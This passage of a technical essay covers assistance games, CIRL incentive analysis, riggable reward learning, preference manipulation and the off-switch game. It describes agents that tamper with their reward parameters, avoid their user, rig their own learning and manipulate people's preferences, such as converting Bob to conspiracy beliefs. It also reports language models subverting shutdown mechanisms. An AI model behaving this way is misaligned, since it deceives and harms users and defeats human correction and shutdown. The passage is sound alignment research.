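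In the three-step diagram of the assistance game, the agent therefore never has an instrumental control incentive on the preferences, however anyone behaves at the other steps, because none of its actions has a path to $\Theta^H$. But there is a path from its first action to the human's second action and on to the reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to A^H_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The graph therefore permits an incentive to influence what the human does, but it doesn't prove that the agent has one, because the function attached to an arrow can ignore its input. A graph can prove only the absence of an incentive. Carey adds that nobody has established how often the incentives a graph permits actually occur, and that their strength depends on numbers the graph doesn't contain. Like Kenton and colleagues, he warns that the proofs of absence are less secure when another player studies the agent and adapts to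 it.

### Direct learning

What would the agent want to do with the human's behaviour, if that behaviour were purely a source of evidence? In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues analyse this case under the name direct learning. The agent maximises the reward that the human's true preferences assign, and it learns about these preferences from data $D_t$ that the human provides. This is the part of their diagram that matters here:

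```
ΘH ----+----------------------+
       |                      |
       v                      v
A1 --> D2 ....> A2            R3
|               |             ^
|               v             |
+----> S2 ----> S3 -----------+
```

The agent's first action can affect the data, for example by prompting a question. The data then informs its second action. The authors make three assumptions, each of which rules out some arrows:

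1. The data is private to the agent: no arrow leads from the data to any state.
2. The data is uninformative about how the world works: no arrow leads from the preferences to any state.
3. The reward doesn't depend on the data: no arrow leads from the data to any reward.

By the first and third assumptions, every directed path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's actions, so the data can affect the payoff only by informing the agent's decisions. By the second assumption, the data can inform the agent only about the preferences. This gives the paper's Claim 4, that the only instrumental goal a direct-learning agent can have for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward.

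It may seem that the agent could still prefer a convenient answer to an informative one. Bayes' rule removes this motive, because the agent's updated belief $b'$ equals, on average, its earlier belief $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}[b'(\theta)] = b(\theta).$$

The agent can expect evidence to make it more certain, but not to move its belief in a direction it chooses. If it could make the human say "paperclips" regardless of what they prefer, the answer would be equally probable under every $\theta$. The agent's belief would not change, and its batch would be worth 50. An honest answer would raise this to 67.5. But under reward modelling, the forced answer would itself increase the agent's reward.

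This reasoning assumes that the agent's model of the human accounts for the agent's interference. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model of a roughly rational human doesn't, because tampered data may no longer resemble rational behaviour. An agent with such a model could treat an answer it had forced as sincere.

### Rocks and diamonds

In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds and no rocks there, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. But the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks instead. The function has two parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, each either $+1$ or $-1$. If the agent visits the user's square, both parameters change to their intended values. If it steps on the square that stands for a parameter, that parameter's sign flips.

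An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and then collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0. Other designs behave differently on the same grid:

| Design | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it observes | Sets both parameters to $+1$, gathers rocks and diamonds |
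| Plans with its current reward function and foresees that an update would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user, gathers rocks |
| Plans with its current reward function as if no update would change its later behaviour | Neither avoids the user nor touches the parameters, gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, gathers diamonds |

The direct-learning agent gains nothing from the parameter squares, because its payoff depends on what the user wants and not on the installed function. It visits the user for information, which is the best policy only if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. If the grid also contained an unreliable source, the agent would ignore it. The agent's good behaviour therefore depends on a correct view of who is reliable, which the designer has to supply.

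### When the human's action has effects of its own

CIRL violates the first assumption of direct learning because the human's action also changes the state. The human's second action can affect $S_3$ and $R_3$ without going through any action of the agent. Claim 4 therefore doesn't apply, and the agent may want to influence the human's action for its effects on the state and reward.

Suppose the agent begins by setting out materials. If it sets out materials for both items, the human makes two of their favourite. If it sets out only a machine for making paperclips quickly, the human makes 60 paperclips, whichever item they prefer. The agent then makes its own batch as before.

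| | Human's items thrown away | Human's items count |
|---|---|---|
| Both materials | 67.5 | 1.5 + 67.5 = 69 |
| Paperclip machine only | 50 | 30 + 50 = 80 |

If the human's items go in the bin, the data is private, and the agent lets the human choose. If the items count, the agent sets out the machine whenever that gets the human to make more than 38 paperclips, and so gives up the chance to learn.

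The agent still has no reason to want a misleading answer, but it now has a reason to do without one. On average this is good for the human, since both players share the payoff and 80 is more than 69. But it can be bad for a particular human. If $\theta$ is 0.1, the machine leads to a total of 56, while a free choice would have led to 82.8. An agent with a correct prior accepts this risk knowingly and gets a higher average payoff over many humans. If its prior is wrong, it has avoided the evidence that could have shown the error.

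A designer could restore the first assumption by having the human state their preferences through a channel that affects nothing else, such as a form. But then the agent would lose the evidence from the human's ordinary work, which is much of what CIRL was meant to use.

### Learning that the agent can rig

Direct learning is one way to stop an agent from choosing what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of when this is possible. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ once the agent has its complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment $\mu$ alone determines how probable each reward function is, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

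$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A weaker property is for the learning process to be *unriggable*, which means that the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over possible outcomes, is the same for all its policies. If some policy can change this average, the process is *riggable*.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who has learned to value banking, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who has learned to value medicine. The same learning rule can have any of these properties, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

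| The child's belief | The learning process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are the same for both parents, but the answers may differ |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent |

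Riggable learning can make an agent do worse according to every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her and gets a reward of 9, because asking the father would lead to a reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce such behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process can.

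Another experiment used agents trained on a small grid where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. In one version, the agent can predict that both parents will say "doctor", but its learning rule gives the two careers equal probability until it asks. It therefore never asks and goes straight for the banker's money, which it values at 4.9. Under the correct reward function, this gives a reward of −0.1, while going for the doctor's stethoscope would have given 0.9. A Bayesian agent could not do this, because predicting both parents' answers would already have settled its belief.

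An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. For example, a coin toss will decide both which side an agent plays in a chess game and which side it is rewarded for. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the link between the two, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each side is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the link because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

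A correctly specified assistance game is uninfluenceable in this sense, because $\theta$ is fixed before play begins. A system that adopts the human's latest instruction as its reward function is usually riggable, even if its designers think it is learning what the human wants.

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can become uninfluenceable if the agent uses the result that the process *would* have had under some fixed policy. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write one itself. If they tell it to maximise the one that someone would have written if the designers had never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. Everitt and colleagues see a practical advantage over direct learning, in which the designer must specify the human model. Here the agent may be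 able to learn from experience how people update a reward function. But it may ignore a real correction if the human wouldn't have made it in the imagined situation.

Uninfluenceable learning also makes it hard for the designers to change their minds later. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance. If the agent is instructed to ask a parent, for example, they have to define "parent" and "asking".

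### How far would it go to find out?

An agent that only wants better information can still do harm to get it. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might forcefully interrogate the user. Neither Claim 4 nor uninfluenceability rules this out, since a forced answer can be perfectly informative.

An assistance-game agent has some safeguard against excessive questioning that a pure information-seeker lacks, because the human's dislike of interrogation is part of the payoff. In the office, an agent that has seen the human's two items would gain only about 0.3 from learning $\theta$ exactly, so it won't ask a question that bothers the human more than that. But the value of information grows with the stakes. If the agent's batch were a thousand times larger, the same knowledge would be worth about 278 and the interrogation would be just as unpleasant, so the agent would be willing to cause the human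 much more discomfort. This may be the right trade if the model includes everything the human dislikes about interrogation, but the agent will ignore anything the model leaves out, such as the human's dignity.

The agent could also make the data more informative by getting the human to act more like its human model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that randomly assigned people to different ways of stating preferences between two paths. In one experiment, some people answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered a question worded to bring their choices closer to the mathematical model that a learning algorithm assumes. Researchers, not an AI agent, influenced people in these experiments, and they did so to get better data. An agent with the motive in Claim 4 would have the same reason to train its human to behave as its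 model predicts.

### When the agent can change the preferences

All these results assume that the agent can't affect $\Theta^H$. If it can, the diagram contains the path $A_1 \to \Theta^H_2 \to R_2$, which meets the test for an instrumental control incentive. The more the agent has learned about $\Theta^H$, the better it can act on this incentive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personal models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that knows a user's values and vulnerabilities gradually shifts their preferences towards its own objectives.

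*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this situation with a state and a reward parameter $\theta$ that both change over time and that the agent's actions can affect. In its main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing turns him back. Ordinary Bob values the system doing nothing at 10 and showing him conspiracy theories at −100. As a believer, he values the system doing nothing at −100 and showing him conspiracy theories at 100.

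If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, two steps of doing nothing are worth 20, and two steps of conspiracy content are worth −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 and conspiracy content 100. The system therefore converts him if it plans three steps ahead or more. Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably help, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the harm from lost trust comes later.

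The assistance game avoids this by evaluating every step with one fixed $\theta$. If someone's preferences really do change, their future is still judged by the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues show that this causes other problems. If Bob is a believer at the start, the best policy is to keep him one and to convert him back if he ever leaves, which they call reward lock-in. Judging by the initial preferences can also push someone away from them. In the paper's example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An agent that serves this ambition makes him a poet, after which he hates it and would rather stop, but the agent keeps encouraging him.

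Another of their examples links this to steering human actions. In a cooking game, a human and an agent make soup together, and the human comes to like whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a human who enjoys delivering onions can earn more reward than one who enjoys delivering plates. If the agent maximises the human's satisfaction at each moment, it has an incentive to block the plates until the human gives in and delivers onions, which they then come to enjoy. If it maximises satisfaction of the human's original preference for delivering plates, it has an incentive to keep them away from the onions so that they never come to like delivering them.

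Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each either leads to influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the agent often does nothing. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to inaction, which leaves only inaction in Bob's case.

They also argue that no general formula can solve the problem. In their example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges. Her case has the same diagram, probabilities and rewards as Bob's, and only the labels differ. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but any rule based only on those shared features must treat them alike. One could object that the model leaves out whatever distinguishes the two cases, such as what each person thinks about being influenced. Carroll and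 colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant in practice. The objection seems right in principle, but the designer must still find out which changes of preference a person would accept.

Some proposals are meant to limit influence without settling which kinds are legitimate. Carey discusses a recommender system that earns reward for the clicks users would have made if they had seen only posts that don't change their opinions. This removes the incentive to change opinions to get clicks. The system may still change opinions as a side effect, because the posts that suit a user's original tastes may also be persuasive.

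*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on influence, whether intended or not. It compares how a person's preferences would develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and limits both the total divergence and the change at any one step. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor. The designer still has to choose the baseline, and how they enforce the limit also matters. Carey shows that if the designer subtracts a penalty from the payoff whenever preferences stray from a baseline, the agent acquires an instrumental control incentive on those preferences, because it gains by keeping them close to the baseline. A recommender with such a penalty might hide posts by political campaigners to stop users from changing their minds.

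## What changes when the human is a player and not only a source of data?

In the previous section, the human's action was mostly a chance node, so only the agent made decisions. If the human's action is a decision node, the same incentive tests apply to the human. In the single-round game, a directed path runs from the human's action through the agent's action to the reward, so the human can have an instrumental control incentive on the agent's action. The human can act on this incentive only by choosing what evidence to give the agent, which amounts to teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that designers don't have to write teaching or learning into the objective, because the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn.

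### One payoff, different information

The assistance game is a team problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues relate it to team decision theory, a field dating back at least to 1962 that studies how decision-makers with a common goal should cooperate. The human and the agent share a goal, but they can still do badly because they can't pool what they know. If the human could tell the agent $\theta$, a single planner could choose both actions. In the game, the human's actions have to both advance the task and inform the agent about $\theta$, and the action that best advances the task may not be the most informative one.

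The players also have to agree on what a signal means. Suppose the human has a private code in which two staples mean "make paperclips". This works well with an agent that knows the code and very badly with one that doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore separate the task of computing the best pair of policies from the task of getting two independent parties to arrive at matching policies. The best pair shows what the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. A designer can program the agent but not the human. In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the second task to future work.

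### Why the expert is not the best teacher

In the office-supplies game, take a human with $\theta = 0.49$, who likes staples very slightly better than paperclips. The agent expects an expert, meaning someone who makes whatever is worth most to them at that moment. The human has three options:

| Human makes | Worth | Agent then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
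| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

When $\theta = 0.49$, an expert makes two staples, and the agent makes too many staples in response. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the agent's batch. Making one of each is best whenever 51 is more than both $92\theta$ and $92(1-\theta)$, so for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). An expert has no reason to make one of each unless $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

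Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total payoff from 69 to 69.27. The gain is small, but even an expert human paired with an agent that knew $\theta$ exactly would average only 69.28. The agent doesn't have to know that it is being taught. When the human chooses one of each, an agent expecting an expert infers that $\theta$ is 0.5, while an agent expecting a teacher infers a range centred on 0.5, but both then make 50 of each.

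Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with a program playing the human. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The agent then starts from a random square and has to collect reward alone, using what it inferred from the human's path. The reward depends on either 3 or 10 known features of each location, with weights that only the human knows. An expert drives straight to the best spot and stays there, so the agent learns where that spot is and little else. The teaching program instead picks the path $\tau$ that maximises

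$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the agent would expect from someone with preferences $\theta$. $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will sacrifice to make the path representative. In the paper's illustration, the teaching path visits both high-reward areas.

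The experiment used 500 random sets of weights for each number of features. The main measure was regret, the reward the agent lost by not knowing the true weights. Teaching beat expert demonstration on regret and on two measures of how well the agent had recovered the reward function, with F statistics above 962 ($p < 0.0001$). Such high values mean that the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure its size. Regret was lowest when the agent expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. An agent that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the human's path, while one that expects perfection finds many preferences that would lead to the same path.

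### Turning two players into one planner

Finding the best policies for two players with different information is extremely hard in general, and the time required can grow doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the assistance game is easier because the human's only private information is $\theta$. They reduce it to a problem with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator:

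1. The coordinator sees the state and both players' past actions, but not $\theta$.
2. At each step it gives the agent an action and the human a decision rule, which lists what to do for every possible $\theta$.
3. The human looks up their own $\theta$ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
4. The coordinator sees this action. Because it wrote the rule, it knows which values of $\theta$ fit the action, and it updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

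The coordinator knows exactly what the agent knows, so the two hold the same belief about $\theta$. For every pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same reward. In the influence diagram, the human's action becomes a chance node again, with arrows from $\Theta^H$ and from the coordinator's choice of rule. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which a single decision-maker can't see part of the state. Its state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so it has only $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ states.

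The drawback is the number of rules. A rule chooses one of the human's actions separately for each possible $\theta$, so the coordinator has

$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |\mathcal{A}|$$

options at each step. If $\theta$ in the office could only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there would be $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ rules for a human with three possible actions. With twice as many values of $\theta$, there would be over 31 billion.

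Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this factor. Their method relies on the order in which planning algorithms work, which is backwards from the end of the game. When such an algorithm evaluates a plan for the agent, it already knows how the agent will respond to each human action. The human knows $\theta$ and the state, so the algorithm can compute what each action is worth to them:

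$$Q^H(s, \theta, a^H) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta),$$

where $v(a^H)$ is the agent's plan after seeing $a^H$, and $\alpha$ is the value of following that plan. For each $\theta$, the algorithm keeps the human action with the highest $Q^H$ and discards the rest. This can't lose the optimum, because the players share a payoff and the human's best reply to a plan is also the team's.

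In the office, the agent has three possible responses to each of three human actions, which makes 27 plans. For each plan and each of the 11 values of $\theta$, the algorithm compares three totals, as in the table for $\theta = 0.49$. It uses 891 totals in all and no list of rules.

Malik and colleagues timed their method on a cooking game in which the human wants one of several recipes and each player adds one ingredient, or nothing, per turn. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while theirs solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With approximate planning, it handled up to seven ingredients. The method also works for humans who make mistakes, if the probability of each action depends on its value $Q^H$. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, $\pi^H(a^H)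 \propto \exp(\beta Q^H)$, in which a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable human.

### What teaching looks like in the solutions

In one version of the cooking game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes) and can't say which. In the best solution, the agent starts with meat, then a human who wants soup adds tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. The agent can infer from the waiting that the human wants a sandwich, because it knows that a human who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. Adding bread would also help make the sandwich, but it would show the human's goal less clearly because soup needs bread too. In games with three ingredients, the best pair of policies always produced the right recipe. When the human acted as if alone and the agent responded to that behavior, the pair failed up to half the time.

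Malik and colleagues then paired simulated humans with agents that expected different behaviour. Averaged over four kinds of agent, the success rates were:

| | Human chooses perfectly | Human makes random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 94% | 91% |
| Human acts as if alone | 70% | 41% |

The agent's expectations mattered much less. Three of the four kinds of agent averaged 76 or 77 percent over all the humans, and the fourth averaged 66 percent. Most of the gain in this game therefore came from the human's teaching, and an agent that didn't expect to be taught could still benefit from it.

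Whether real people teach is a separate question. In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with an agent trained to expect teaching and with one trained to expect ordinary behaviour. The agent that expected teaching did significantly better only with five recipes, the hardest setting, although 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both agents, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters had told everyone which agent was the "student", and 10 of the participants had a technical background.

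### How large a game can anyone solve?

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why exact solutions don't scale, even in games with a single exchange. An agent's policy in such a game is a list with one response for each human action, and the human picks the action whose response best suits their $\theta$. Adding a response helps less when the list already has good ones. Their algorithms use these diminishing returns to reach the 63 percent guarantee mentioned earlier. Improving on that guarantee would still be intractable even if one planner chose both policies.

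Coordination then adds its own loss, which in their analysis depends on how often the human's strategy changes and how quickly the agent adapts, so a human who sticks to one way of signalling is easier to assist. But their human also has to run a learning algorithm, and their agent sees its reward after each round, which the agent in the standard diagram never does.

Laidlaw and colleagues handled more than $10^{400}$ possible goals by using a fixed model of the human instead of also solving for the human's strategy. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, looks for the best response to that model. Planning is still hard because the Minecraft house stands in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and there are over 20,000 possible actions. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

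Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent easily built houses when it could see the plan, but when the plan was hidden, its share of the finished house was zero. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Several adjustments, including rewarding the agent only for its own blocks, raised its share to 7 percent. They warn that with this reward the task is no longer an assistance game, and that such an agent might prevent the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

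AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. This search requires predictions of what will happen next and how much reward it will bring, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden $\theta$. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore has four outputs. Two come from AlphaZero and estimate which actions are promising and how good the current situation is. The other two supply the missing information by predicting which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next.

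The researchers built the human model from only 18 recorded episodes with five people. In half of the episodes, an experienced player acted as the assistant. Simulated humans trained only to earn reward were unrealistically good, finishing at least 99 percent of the house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people. Those trained only by imitation finished about 41 percent at best. The final model combined imitation with search and finished 75 percent.

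They then compared AssistanceZero with agents trained the way companies train language models. One was pretrained to predict human building actions, and another was then fine-tuned to imitate the expert assistant.

| Agent | Share of the house built by the agent | Building actions by the simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Pretraining | 2.3% | 240 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 2.9% | 241 |
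| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned agent's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones. The comparison between the two agents isn't entirely even, because the fine-tuned agent had only nine episodes with an expert assistant to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought hard to apply to a task where single moves are difficult to judge.

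### One round of reasoning about each other

AssistanceZero doesn't model a human who changes their behaviour because the agent is learning from it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* models such a human again, for a special class of games. Its example is a block-building task in which two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and the human and then the agent each place one more. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

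Suppose the agent assumes that the human builds as if alone. A human who wants the low shape must then place a block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape is equally happy with either position. If the agent's prior probability for the low shape is $b$, then after seeing a block at the side it believes in the low shape with probability

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

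If $b$ is 0.2, this comes to one third, so the agent puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the agent adds the side block and again completes the tall shape. The human can't get the low shape. This happens whenever $b$ is below one third, even if the human is perfectly rational.

One further round of reasoning fixes this, with a human who anticipates this agent's response and expects it to make an occasional mistake. If they want the low shape, placing a block at the side makes the agent slightly more likely to add another there. If they want the tall shape, placing a block on top is slightly safer. The two goals now lead to different actions, so an agent that expects such a human can be certain they want the low shape if they place a block at the side, however unlikely it thought this before (provided the prior isn't zero).

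The paper proves that this single round gives an optimal solution of the whole game if each goal has its own signals and giving the right signal doesn't reduce the human's reward. The computation takes time proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |\mathcal{A}^H| \cdot |\mathcal{A}|$. The office-supplies game doesn't meet the first condition, because it has infinitely many values of $\theta$ and only three human actions.

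"Corrigible" in this result means only that the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the agent believed at the start. The proof doesn't cover shutdown, or an agent that resists or manipulates. It also assumes the limit of perfect rationality. The human's reason to prefer one position over the other can be tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the imagined agent becomes more reliable. The paper suggests that people might still settle on the convention because it stands out, as they might pick noon for a meeting when nobody has named a time.

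If the human doesn't follow the convention, the new agent can do worse than the old one. With $b$ at 0.2, the old agent always builds the tall shape and is right 80 percent of the time. The new agent is always right with a human who teaches. With humans who build as if alone, it is right only 60 percent of the time, because those who want the tall shape start at the side half the time, and the agent then builds the low shape. The paper answers concerns of this kind by pointing out that the new agent responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. However, only people who know how the agent will interpret their actions can use this control.

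### Language models

No deployed AI system is publicly known to be a solution to an assistance game. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues only outlined how to train a language model in one. Chat messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would replace $\theta$. One language model would play the human, and another, which could read the task description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

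In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) write that nobody had applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They attribute this to the assumption that preferences are fixed and come from a known list. But someone planning a cake may begin with "buy cake ingredients" and only later add "no dairy". Their version of the game replaces $\theta$ with a set of goals in plain language that can change during the conversation. A language model proposes possible goals, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones. They do not claim that the method is optimal.

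One test shows that the difficulty lies in coming up with candidate goals. On 30 multiple-choice questions, pairwise comparison always found the right goal if it was among the candidates. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to about a third, no better than with simpler methods.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use a "conversational assistance game" to decide when an agent should ask a question. The agent considers the human's possible intentions, simulates the human's answer under each, and estimates how much better it could then act. It asks only if the expected gain is worth the human's trouble. This is the value of information from the previous section, with a language model estimating the quantities. On a benchmark of household tasks, the method satisfied 56 to 59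 percent of the human's hidden preferences, against 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they had more time to think. The method looks only one question ahead, and language models played the humans in these tests.

Other researchers train language models by reinforcement learning in conversations with simulated humans. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) comes close to the approach that Laidlaw and colleagues outlined, since the simulated human has an intention that the assistant can't see. It warns that an assistant trained this way may fit the simulator too closely and fail with real people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the assistant's reward is the average rating that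 the simulated human gives it over the conversation, which is closer to reward modelling than to an assistance game.

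## Why would the agent let the human switch it off?

In the games so far, the human could influence the agent mainly by giving it evidence. An off switch gives the human more direct control, if the agent leaves it alone. An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the objective once switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that this holds for any goal, as long as the agent treats the goal as settled and sees human intervention as interference with no corrective value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

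An agent in an assistance game is uncertain about its goal, and the human's intervention is evidence about what that goal is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this gives the agent a reason to keep its off switch working.

### The game and its diagram

Suppose the agent is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for the human. The action is worth $U$ to the human, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The human knows $U$, while the agent has only a prior over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

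- **Act.** It carries out the action without giving the human a chance to stop it, for example by disabling the switch.
- **Switch itself off.**
- **Wait.** It tells the human what it intends to do, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The influence diagram needs four nodes. The reward depends on the human's preferences $\Theta^H$, the agent's decision $A$ and the human's decision $A^H$. The human sees their own preferences and the agent's move, but the agent sees nothing before it chooses:

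```
ΘH -----------+
 :            |
 v            v
AH ---------> R
 ^            ^
 :            |
 A -----------+
```

The path $\Theta^H \to A^H \to R$ carries information about the human's preferences through the human's choice. If the agent acts or switches itself off, this path has no effect, because the human can no longer change the outcome. If the agent waits, a human who wants the hotel gets it and one who doesn't can refuse. The agent doesn't have to learn anything for this to work, because the human already knows their own preferences and makes the choice.

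In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) add a second decision for the agent, which chooses whether to obey the human's shutdown request. Their diagram can therefore represent a chatbot that receives a shutdown request but opens a new window to continue the conversation. In the off-switch game, the human's choice takes effect automatically. This difference matters only if the agent can mishandle the human's choice or the human can choose wrongly.

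### Why waiting is best with a rational human

A rational human lets the agent go ahead if $U$ is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as much as $U$ and at least as much as 0. The same must then be true of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

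The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The difference between them, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call $\Delta$, is the agent's incentive to wait:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

The first term is the expected benefit that the agent would give up by switching itself off. The second is the expected harm that it would risk by acting. $\Delta$ is strictly positive exactly when the agent assigns positive probability to each of $U > 0$ and $U < 0$. Waiting is no better than acting if the agent is sure that the action can't do harm, and no better than switching itself off if it is sure that the action can't do good.

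Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3:

| | Action is good (0.7) | Action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Letting the human decide raises the agent's expected payoff by 3, from 4 to 7, because the human prevents a loss of 10 in the 30 percent of cases where the action is bad and changes nothing when it is good. Observing the preferences directly would raise the expected payoff by the same amount, so waiting for a rational human gives the agent the full value of information of the preference node.

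Even an agent that is 99% sure its action is good should wait, because acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The advantage of waiting is only 0.1, and it disappears if the agent is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution, the incentive to wait grows as the distribution gets wider and shrinks as its mean moves away from zero in either direction.

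The agent has an incentive to wait for the human only if the human's choice depends on $U$. If the switch were random and let the agent go ahead with probability $q$ whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$. This is never more than the better of acting and switching off. With a fair coin, waiting would be worth 2 in the example, while acting is worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this case as replacing the human's decision node with a chance node. The incentive disappears because there is no longer a link from the preferences to the human's choice. A chance node can keep that link. Carey and Everitt, for example, use one for the human's request and let it depend on the human's values.

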